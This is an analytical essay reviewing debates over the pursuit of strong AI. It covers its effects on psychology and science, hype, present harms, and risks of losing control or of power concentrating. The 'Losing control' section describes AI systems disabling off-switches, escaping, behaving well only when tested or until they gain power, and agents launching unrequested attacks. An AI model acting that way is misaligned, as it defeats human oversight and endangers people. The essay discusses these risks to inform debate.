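Peter Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 psychology studies that a large international project had repeated with people. In six, they could not do the planned analysis because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. It reproduced the original results of three of the other eight. Later models have done better at predicting averages. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the effects researchers had measured in people.

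That success does not remove the risk, because researchers can trust a model's prediction about a new question only if the question resembles ones on which someone has already compared the model with people. Psychologists often run experiments because no such comparison exists. Van Rooij and Guest object more fundamentally that treating a decoy as a person is a category error and dehumanising.

Replacing human participants with AI simulations could also narrow the range of people whom psychologists study. Supporters hope the simulations will represent groups that are hard to recruit. M. J. Crockett and Lisa Messeri, who coined the term "AI surrogates" for these simulations, argue in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* that this hope is an illusion. Psychology already relies too heavily on participants from rich Western countries and on artificial tasks,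 and they think surrogates would entrench both habits.

A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, accepts this criticism of surrogates but distinguishes them from tools that make it easier to study a wider range of people, such as a model that helps a team translate its questionnaire. The distinction also matters for the fourth link, because a researcher who tries out an experiment on a model and then runs it with people will find out if the model was misleading.

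Guest and van Rooij reject many AI tools as well. *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists* opposes handing programming, writing or theorising to AI, and even calls contemporary AI research misconduct. Most of these objections to using AI tools would apply even if nobody were trying to build strong AI.

### Predicting people and explaining them

Many cognitive scientists who use AI models want to predict what people do, not replace them, so that they can find out what their theories have missed.

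In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model that they had trained further on the results of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied that Centaur does not behave like a person outside its training conditions. In a test of short-term memory it could recall 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. A good model of human memory has to reproduce human forgetting. This supports the third link, since a model with an excellent record of prediction was very unlike people on a simple task.

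Van Rooij and Guest would object even if Centaur had forgotten the same digits that people forget, because predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them by the moon's gravity, and although the tables are still accurate, they are not a theory of the tides. Van Rooij and Guest also distinguish a task from a capacity. Remembering a list of digits is a task that psychologists use to study memory, so a program that performs it as people do is not yet a theory of how memory works in the rest of life.

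Binz and colleagues did use Centaur to improve an explanation. In one experiment, people had chosen between two products using several experts' ratings. The researchers started with a simple rule for how people decide, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. These cases suggested that people were combining two strategies instead of switching between them. A revised rule explained the choices in a way that was still simple enough to understand, and it predicted them about as well as Centaur. Accurate tide tables can be useful in the same way, because a theory of the tides that doesn't match them probably needs correcting.

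The dispute about brain activity is similar. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of people's brains as they read or listened to language. In some of the data, the best models predicted nearly all the variation not due to noise. The researchers asked whether such models could help reverse-engineer the brain mechanisms behind higher cognition.

Guest and colleagues criticise this way of reasoning with the example of porcelain. Europeans tried for centuries to copy Chinese porcelain. Johann Böttger succeeded in Saxony in 1708, and in 1794 Josiah Spode developed bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones. Someone who wants a dinner plate needs only a close match in whiteness and strength, whatever the recipe. Computation is different, because two systems can produce the same results by different steps. The parts of a digital clock correlate with the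 parts of an analogue clock, but we learn little about how one works by studying the other. On this argument, a correlation between a language model and a brain does not show that they process language in the same way.

Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues tested what such correlations measure. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, and they found that under one common way of dividing recordings into training and test data, a feature that only tracked closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. For untrained models, the length and position of each sentence accounted for much of the apparent match with the brain. These results weaken some of the evidence that language models are brain-like. They also show researchers correcting the error by ordinary scientific means, whereas the fourth link is that researchers will often fail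 to do so.

Van Rooij and colleagues propose that psychologists use concepts from computer science to develop theories instead of trying to build a mind. A psychologist can describe a mental ability as a precise problem, work out whether a brain could solve it with realistic resources, and revise the theory if it could not. Computer simulations can still serve as thought experiments that show what would follow if a theory were true. This approach is slower than training a network, which van Rooij and colleagues say is unavoidable.

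Other psychologists expect a more direct benefit from AI. Judith Fan of Stanford University, whose work appeared in the same special issue as Van Rooij and Guest's 2026 warning, recommends using generative AI to study how people create pictures, stories and music. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*, Fan uses drawing to show how much the field has missed by avoiding open-ended tasks.

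This harm depends on the infeasibility claim more for some makeist beliefs than for others. The Ingenia theorem, if it held, would refute only the belief that people can rebuild cognition. The belief that rebuilding cognition is enough to explain it could be false even if strong AI were easy, since parents produce human minds without knowing how minds work. For psychology, it matters whether a system is human-like, and a human-level system that worked by quite different means would be the most convincing decoy. A truly human-like system would make the harm much smaller, because researchers could change its parts one at a time and run experiments that would be unethical or impossible on people. They would still need a theory to make sense of the results.

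### AGI as the goal of AI research

The second argument is about AI research itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. The paper claims that the goal of AGI makes each trap worse, though not that it created them.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
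|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word for different goals and think they agree | News reports repeat claims about AGI as if the term had a settled meaning |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about values as purely technical | A 2007 definition of "universal intelligence" rates a system by its success across all computable environments, without asking which abilities are worth having |
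| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck decide the goal, not its merits | OpenAI defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which leaves out other kinds of value |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Engineers cannot test a system under normal operating conditions if its makers advertise it for every environment |
| Normalized exclusion | Experts in other fields and people whom the technology will affect have no say | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could earn at least $100 billion in profits |

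The "imagination" example shows how a vague goal could lead to bad science. Researchers can check the claim that a model identifies hidden objects with 80% accuracy. But someone who says that the model has imagination, and is therefore a step towards AGI, has not specified what result would count against this. Other researchers may then build on the claim without testing it.

The argument works, though, only if pursuing AGI makes such claims more common or more harmful. One could test this by comparing papers that present their results as progress towards AGI with papers that report similar experiments without mentioning it. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right, researchers in the first group should ignore rival explanations more often, and their results should be harder to replicate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite examples and earlier criticism but make no such comparison. Some of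 the traps are clearly common in work that doesn't aim at AGI. Researchers also chase benchmark records in translation and image recognition, because a record helps them publish.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want computing power spread more evenly across different aims and methods. The pursuit of AGI has crowded out other AI research if investors would have paid for that research instead. But if they paid only because they hoped for AGI, much of that money would otherwise never have reached AI research.

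Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss at length one opposing view, that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Google DeepMind's graded scale, for example, separates disagreements about what AGI is from disagreements about when it will come and how dangerous it would be. Like the official levels of driving automation, it could also tie each level of ability to particular risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps.

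Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three reasons for dropping AGI as a goal. First, they think a field as broad as AI needs many specific goals, though many people like AGI because it gives the field a single one. Second, they argue that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully a researcher defines them. Third, they fear that people who focus on AGI lose sight of who the technology is for. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

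The argument about hype is the most persuasive, because companies and newspapers can use the term "AGI" however they like, even if a research paper defines it carefully. The proposed alternative, "benefiting human beings", is harder to defend because it is at least as vague as AGI and people disagree about it just as much. Its proponents could answer that it forces researchers to ask who benefits, whereas aiming at AGI lets them avoid the question, but it would still need the specific goals that they recommend elsewhere.

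### What a broad goal has produced

Supporters of AGI research can reply that a broad goal leads people to look for general methods, which then prove useful in unexpected places. DeepMind studied games because they were convenient for testing general learning. In 2017 it presented AlphaZero, a single method that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Five years later its researchers treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, as another game. The resulting program, AlphaTensor, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices in 47 multiplications instead of the previous 49, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1.

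Large language models are a more important case. OpenAI trained them on text on all kinds of subjects in pursuit of AGI, and the same kind of model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. Someone who only wanted a better translation program would have had little reason to train a model so broadly.

However, general methods can come from narrow goals. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, to improve machine translation. Pursuing a general goal can also produce specialised tools. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* points out that AI's breakthroughs in protein biology and nuclear fusion came from systems designed for specific scientific problems. One of these systems, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins and was built by DeepMind, a laboratory that was aiming at AGI.

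To show that the broad goal was necessary, its defenders would need cases in which researchers with narrower goals would have taken much longer to find the same method. Such cases can't be confirmed, because nobody can rerun the history of AI. But some researchers aiming at AGI have done excellent work, so the traps are avoidable.

Neither the traps nor this defence depends much on whether strong AI is feasible. A goal can be achievable but too vague to guide research, and people can discover useful methods while pursuing a goal they never reach.

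### Illusions of understanding

A different worry is that AI will give scientists correct answers that they do not understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes four roles that scientists imagine for AI. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate supplies data in place of people or other things that are hard to study, a Quant analyses datasets too large or complex for people, and an Arbiter reviews papers. Scientists are drawn to these roles because they hope AI will be faster and less biased than they are. Messeri and Crockett think this trust exposes scientists to three illusions.

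Scientists under the *illusion of explanatory depth* believe they understand something better than they do. For example, people who use a model that accurately predicts a disease may think they know what the disease looks like. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could also tell which hospital had taken an image, and they often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. A doctor who saw only their accuracy on X-rays from the training hospitals could easily have assumed that the networks had learned only about lungs.

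Scientists under the *illusion of exploratory breadth* believe that they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit AI. Something similar happened without AI when online studies became popular in social science. Researchers began to use more questionnaires and fewer measurements of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

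The *illusion of objectivity* is the mistaken belief that an AI system has no point of view, or can represent everyone's. Its answers reflect its training data and its developers' choices. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists who think AI is neutral will see less need for colleagues with different backgrounds, who might notice what everyone else overlooks.

The psychological link in this argument has some experimental support. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, even though nobody had explained it to them. People also overestimate what they know after searching the internet for explanations. To show that the same effect harms science, researchers would have to find that scientists who use AI feel more confident about their subject than similar scientists who don't, but explain it less well or miss more errors.

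Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that such illusions are older than AI, since every scientist depends on other people's expertise. They also consider some uses low-risk, such as writing code that a researcher could have written unaided. And a scientist can rely on a result without any illusion about it. Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half. Mathematicians can be certain that the theorem is true while knowing that they have not yet absorbed the proof. The illusion would begin if they stopped trying to understand it because a computer had checked it.

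This harm could occur even if strong AI is feasible. Messeri and Crockett think more convincing, human-like systems may make it worse, because scientists will trust them more. Better systems would also make fewer errors, so trusting them would lead to false results less often, but people could still stop understanding why the results are true.

Most of the chain concerns the use of AI tools, so its connection with the pursuit of strong AI is looser. The pursuit contributes if talk of superhuman scientific collaborators makes researchers check the output less, but the experiments on trust that Messeri and Crockett cite mostly vary the task or the workload, not what people believe about AGI. Private ownership of the models is a firmer connection. Companies often keep the details of their models secret, so scientists who use them cannot fully check how a result came about. Crockett (2026) argues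 that the technology industry now wants to turn the production of knowledge into a commodity, which intensifies an old conflict between science's shared values and private interests.

### More papers and more progress

The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but several studies suggest that major discoveries have not kept pace. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they argue that AI could widen the gap by making papers easier to produce without removing whatever limits progress. They warn that science as a whole may not benefit even if AI helps each scientist who uses it.

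If AI increases the number of papers faster than reviewers can check them, more errors could enter the scientific literature. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, 200 of them with a serious error, and reviewers have time to catch 80% of the faulty papers. The other 40 get through. Now suppose AI doubles the number of papers and the share with errors stays the same, but hurried reviewers catch only 40% of the faulty ones. Of the 400 faulty papers, 240 then get through, six times as many as before.

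The number of sound papers also doubles in this example, from 800 to 1,600, so whether the field is worse off depends on how easily readers can find the good papers and how much time they waste on the bad ones. The argument therefore needs evidence that checking or attention is what limits a field. If it is, fields that adopt AI quickly should publish much more than similar fields but make no more lasting discoveries. If the limit is instead money for experiments or a shortage of ideas, AI could fail to speed up science without harming it.

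In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof however long it is, so extra output can turn into progress without using up reviewers' time. But most of the solutions OpenAI published in October 2026 came without code for such checking, so someone has to read them. In biology or psychology, testing a new claim usually requires another experiment.

Amodei, who leads an AI company, has predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* compares such forecasts to the productivity paradox of earlier technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, so the comparison is a better argument that AI's benefits will be delayed than that they will never come.

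Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to AI tools whether or not anyone is trying to build strong AI, but how long the problem lasts depends on whether strong AI is feasible. A system as good as the best human scientists could also review papers, repeat analyses and pick out the few results that matter. If nobody can build one, people will have to keep checking what AI helps them write. Even if one can be built, the strain on science may be greatest before it arrives, while AI is much better at producing papers than at judging them.

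## How aiming at strong AI could harm or benefit society

If strong AI never arrives, governments and investors will have made plans for a technology that does not exist. If it does arrive, people could lose control of it. A few companies could gain too much power in either case.

### Promises that are hard to check

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype" as enthusiasm that relies on promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time in the future. Nobody can check such promises now, so they can attract money and attention for years, whereas enthusiasm for a new product usually fades if the product disappoints.

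AGI suits this kind of promise because people disagree about what it is. An investor can picture it as a source of profit and a general can picture it as a weapon, and both may support the same project. Insulin, by contrast, has one purpose, and everyone can see whether it works. The timing of AGI is also flexible. Investors feel they must hurry while it seems close, but if it takes longer, nobody has clearly broken a promise. Venture capitalists have a particular reason to fund such a goal because they expect most of their investments to fail and a few to bring enormous returns.

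The same promises can influence the law in opposite directions. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and called those deaths a form of murder. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the United States Senate about AI's dangers. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that both approaches give technology leaders a large say in how society prepares for AI. Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, which presents itself as an identity and financial system for the age of AI and so offers to solve a problem that OpenAI is helping to create. Military analysts who compare AGI to nuclear weapons add further pressure, because a country that believes it is in an arms race will build data centres quickly and regulate them lightly.

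This account explains how a false promise could last, but a true one might look the same at first. Early backers of technologies that eventually worked also had to raise money without knowing when the technology would be ready or what people would use it for. Belsunces Gonçalves largely assumes that AGI is infeasible, so the paper cannot be used as evidence that it is. Some of the promises can also be checked. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Hassabis now expects it around then.

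Deep hype could still do harm if AI turns out to be useful but falls short of AGI, because society might have put too many people and too much money into it. The amount of harm depends on where they would otherwise have gone. Society loses less when an AI company hires an engineer who would have designed online advertisements than when it hires one who would have worked on vaccines.

### Distant risks and present harms

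Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing to people. Their 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They complain that the wording of AI companies' voluntary promises to President Biden that summer hinted at an apocalypse and left out such harms. According to *The AI Con* (2025), a review of their book of the same name, they regard "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to save us, as closely related despite their opposite predictions.

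The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres suggest why companies might encourage such talk. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their argument that a company which treats AGI as a safety problem can call itself a protector of humanity's future while it sells unsafe products and avoids responsibility for them. Gebru and Torres also trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether a single label for all of them is informative. Even if the history is right, it does not establish whether AI is dangerous or whether worrying about one danger makes people neglect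 another.

Many of the harms that Bender and Hanna list come from particular uses of AI, not from the pursuit of strong AI. The distraction argument connects the two, but it requires that talk of extinction causes people to neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether it does. One proposed mechanism is that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT's success could instead have brought in the investment, and the speed of development that followed could have made people worry about extinction.

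Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract the general public from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. One experiment found a drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in how serious people thought present harms would be, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. A larger experiment found no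 such drop, and its participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they had read.

The result is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But the participants read a few headlines once and did not have to choose between policies. A regulator with ten inspectors does have to choose, because an inspector checking whether a model can help build biological weapons cannot check software that screens job applicants at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

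Concern about extinction has reached institutions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, point out that a speech to the European Parliament repeated a warning about extinction, and that the European Commission later chose Bengio to chair a group working on its code of practice for AI. But the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also bans social scoring and sets rules for AI systems that employers use in hiring. To show that concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms, critics would need to find protections that legislators dropped or weakened to make room for rules about catastrophes.

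Some measures address both present harms and the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely. For instance, software that spreads false information could weaken a country's response to a pandemic, so someone worried about extinction would have a reason to regulate that software now. A rule that lets outside auditors examine AI systems could also help them find both discrimination and dangerous abilities.

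Bender and Hanna also called the danger imaginary, arguing that language models cannot reason and that they work like enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. This view of the models is hard to maintain now that they help prove famous theorems, but the claim that present harms deserve more attention does not depend on it.

### Losing control

If strong AI is feasible, the most dramatic danger is that its makers will be unable to control it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) identifies the chain of events behind two widely read warnings from that year and questions every step. In this scenario, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems, which build better ones still, until the process produces a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Its goals turn out to differ from ours, and it pursues them at the cost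 of human lives. The mathematician I. J. Good described the beginning of this chain in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the rest in *Superintelligence* (2014).

A system could resist human control even if it had no hatred of people, or no mind at all. Suppose a system scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it does not, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch would raise its expected score from 0.9 to 1. Nearly any task would give it the same incentive, and for similar reasons it could benefit from more money, computing power or copies of itself.

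Engineers could try to remedy this by rewarding the system for letting people switch it off. But they train a neural network by rewarding its behaviour rather than specifying its goals, so two networks that behave identically in training may behave differently when given a real opportunity to escape. Testing for this is difficult because a system that could recognise a test would have a reason to behave well during it.

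The incentive this argument describes is not enough to make a disaster likely, because a system might be unable to plan so far ahead or might never get the chance to act. But the chain of events looks less speculative than it did a few years ago, now that AI speeds up AI research and OpenAI's agents have carried out attacks that nobody asked for.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that even an AGI with the right goals would be dangerous. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already has the means to destroy itself. Klotz suspects that general intelligence itself creates such dangers, so artificial versions would have the same problem. The comparison is not quite fair, because it sets one species against a whole lineage, and one that we notice because it survived.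 Most species without general intelligence have died out. Unlike horseshoe crabs, people can also use their intelligence to prepare for dangers such as asteroids.

### Losing influence

People could also lose control slowly, without any machine rebelling. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, each company and government would have a reason to use them, and ordinary people would lose their bargaining power. They might still vote, but the government would depend much less on their cooperation.

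Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison. A government that funds itself with oil revenue does not need to tax its citizens much, and many political scientists think this makes it less responsive to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Good institutions might therefore protect people's influence if they are in place early enough. Norway's government still needs nurses, teachers and police officers, though, so its experience does not show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

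A small group might use AI to take power. Today someone planning a coup needs the help of many people, any of whom may refuse. The attempt by hardliners to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a leader who could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems would no longer face this obstacle. Solving the problem of control would not be enough, because a system that followed its instructions perfectly would make this danger worse.

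Power can become concentrated without strong AI. Bender argues that it is already moving to the companies that control the data and the computers, and compares them to colonial empires that extract resources and labour. If AGI never comes, those companies will still own the data centres they built to develop it. The danger is greater if they succeed, because their customers and governments could come to depend on them for most kinds of work.

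### What supporters hope to gain

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei says he thinks powerful AI could design biology experiments, invent new methods and run many projects in parallel. He expects this to prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and perhaps to double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He expects the work to take up to a decade rather than a single year, because even a very intelligent system would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to complete clinical trials.

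He is less confident about poverty, because it depends more on human institutions. In his best case, AI would help developing countries grow by 20% a year through better economic decisions and the spread of new technology. After ten years, incomes would be about six times as high. Sub-Saharan Africa, where average output per person is around $2,000 a year, would then reach roughly the level of China today.

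Hassabis has similar hopes. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes him as saying AGI can solve "root-node problems", meaning problems whose solutions make many others easier, such as finding new sources of energy. He also mentions curing terrible diseases and, later, colonising the galaxy. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AGI could increase abundance and greatly speed up the world economy.

These benefits would be enormous, but some may not require strong AI. AlphaFold, a narrow system, already helps biologists. The case for strong AI should count only the benefits that narrower systems could not provide, or could provide only much later. Discovering a treatment also does not ensure that patients receive it. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the mid-twentieth century, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. Jaiswal similarly remarks that hunger and war do not persist simply because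 people lack intelligence.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses the potential for at least 100 trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because the stars will last for billions of years. A delay therefore loses only a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

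His answer changes if he counts only people who are already alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, building it gives people an expected 1,400 × (1 − *q*) years, which is more than 40 unless *q* is above 97%.

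That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but people could also wait until it is safer. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so during a ten-year delay roughly 7.5% of people would die before getting the chance of a much longer life. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% today, the delay would be worthwhile on Bostrom's assumptions if it reduced the risk below about 13%. For many versions of his model, he recommends moving quickly towards the necessary ability and then pausing briefly before using it fully. All these results depend on the assumption that superintelligence would nearly stop ageing, which no one has shown.

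### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the strongest hopes and fears about AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. They do not think that crossing a single threshold called AGI would have sudden effects. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates three stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products, such as a code editor; and people gradually learn to use them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

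On this view, gradual adoption also gives people time to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies would give a system great power before it had proved reliable in less important work. Bostrom imagined a machine that was told to make paperclips and turned the planet into them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that misunderstood instructions so badly would fail at ordinary tasks, and no one would put it in charge of anything. Their argument is less convincing for a system that understands what people want and behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise.

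Kapoor and Narayanan recognise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, because hackers, unlike factories, can use AI without first reorganising how they work. They propose making society more resilient instead of trying to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. They argue that restricting AI models would delay criminals by only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. Enforcing the restrictions for longer would give governments growing control over what people may research and publish.

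Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the article in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes their view that AI is a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They say he accepts this view for the economy but not for safety, because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their makers did not foresee. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, argues that superintelligent systems would change society too much for such comparisons to be safe.

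The limits on how fast society adopts AI also do little to slow work inside an AI company. A company can run its agents on a new model the day training ends and use them to develop the next one. If people lose control of AI inside the company, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms will not matter. The normal-technology view is therefore more persuasive about jobs and economic growth than about loss of control.

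### Weighing the outcomes

The case for or against the pursuit depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how good or bad it would be. A simple way to combine them is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability:

Net value = *p*[(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*] + (1 − *p*)*S* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the pursuit produces strong AI, and *q* is the chance that strong AI causes a catastrophe once it exists. *B* is the benefit if all goes well, and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe. *S* is the value of by-products if the pursuit fails, and *C* covers the resources the attempt uses and the harms it causes, such as pollution.

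Suppose that *B* = 100, *L* = 1,000, *S* = 6 and *C* = 10. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are invented only to show how the result depends on people's beliefs.

| Belief about strong AI | *p* | *q* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly infeasible | 0.01 | 0.01 | about −3 |
| Feasible and fairly safe | 0.5 | 0.01 | 37.5 |
| Feasible and dangerous | 0.5 | 0.2 | −67 |

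In the last row, for example, strong AI would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 on average. Half of that is −60. Adding 3 for the by-products and subtracting 10 for the cost gives −67.

People who doubt that strong AI is feasible and people who fear its success can both oppose pursuing it, but for opposite reasons. Van Rooij and Guest think *p* is practically zero, so society loses something by trying and gets little in return. Bengio thinks both *p* and *q* are high. If van Rooij and Guest are right, Bengio's worst fears will not come true. With the numbers above, anyone who puts *q* higher than about 8.5% should hope van Rooij and Guest are right, because a greater chance of success then makes the result worse. At *q* = 0.2, an attempt with a 1% chance of success loses only about 5, compared with 67 for one with a 50% chance.

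A sceptic could also support the pursuit. If the by-products were worth 12 instead of 6, the first row would come out at about +3, even though strong AI would still almost certainly never arrive. Someone who uses language models every day but does not believe in AGI might hold this view. The pursuit's actual costs and benefits so far are an empirical question, and the answer affects the sceptic's conclusion more than the optimist's.

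The formula can also explain why a company might join a race that it wishes nobody had started. Suppose other companies will carry on regardless, with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, but a careful company could reduce *q* to 0.1 by joining. The result would improve from −67 to −12, so joining is better than staying out, although the whole pursuit still does more harm than good. This resembles Amodei's reasoning. Bengio could object that every company thinks it is the careful one, and that an extra competitor may make the others hurry, which would raise *q*.

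The calculation adds up gains and losses but leaves out who receives them, so a result of 37.5 could mean great wealth for a few people and unemployment for many. It also uses one number for all catastrophes, although a slow loss of political influence is very different from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that it treats success as a single event with a fixed risk, when society can learn from each new system and reduce the risk over time.

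### Small chances of vast gains

If the possible benefit is large enough, the formula seems to justify almost any project. If *B* is a trillion instead of 100 and the other values stay the same, a one-in-a-billion chance of success is worth about 1,000, or a hundred times the cost. A venture capitalist could use this reasoning to defend an investment in AGI however strong the arguments against its feasibility were. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward. Pascal does not believe the stranger, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet.

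Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the result depends mainly on which number someone picks. The possible losses may also be vast. If the loss *L* is always ten times the benefit *B*, success is worth having only when the chance of loss, *q*, is less than 1 in 11. A larger benefit doesn't change that threshold, so it doesn't help an investor who has no good estimate of *q*.

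Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that ignoring all very small chances creates a different problem. Someone could start with a prize they are sure to win and then accept a series of exchanges, each of which multiplies the prize by 1,000 and reduces the chance of winning it by 1% of what it was. Every exchange looks like an excellent deal, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about two in a billion. To avoid this, the person has to refuse one of the exchanges, even though it offers a prize 1,000 times as large for an almost identical chance.

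Sensible precautions against unlikely disasters also rely on small probabilities. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Regulators work hard to prevent plane crashes, although fewer than one flight in a million crashes. But they know that rate from records of many millions of flights, and no such record exists for strong AI. For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in an essay listed in *At a glance*, that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A government without a reliable estimate still has to decide whether to allow the research, and it has to guess at the risk either way.

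The objection to arguments that rest on tiny chances does not apply to everyone who takes the prospect seriously. Amodei and Hassabis think strong AI is likely within a few years, and many surveyed researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at several per cent. To change their minds, a sceptic has to argue that their probabilities are wrong.

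## Experiments on how AI use affects skill, learning and work

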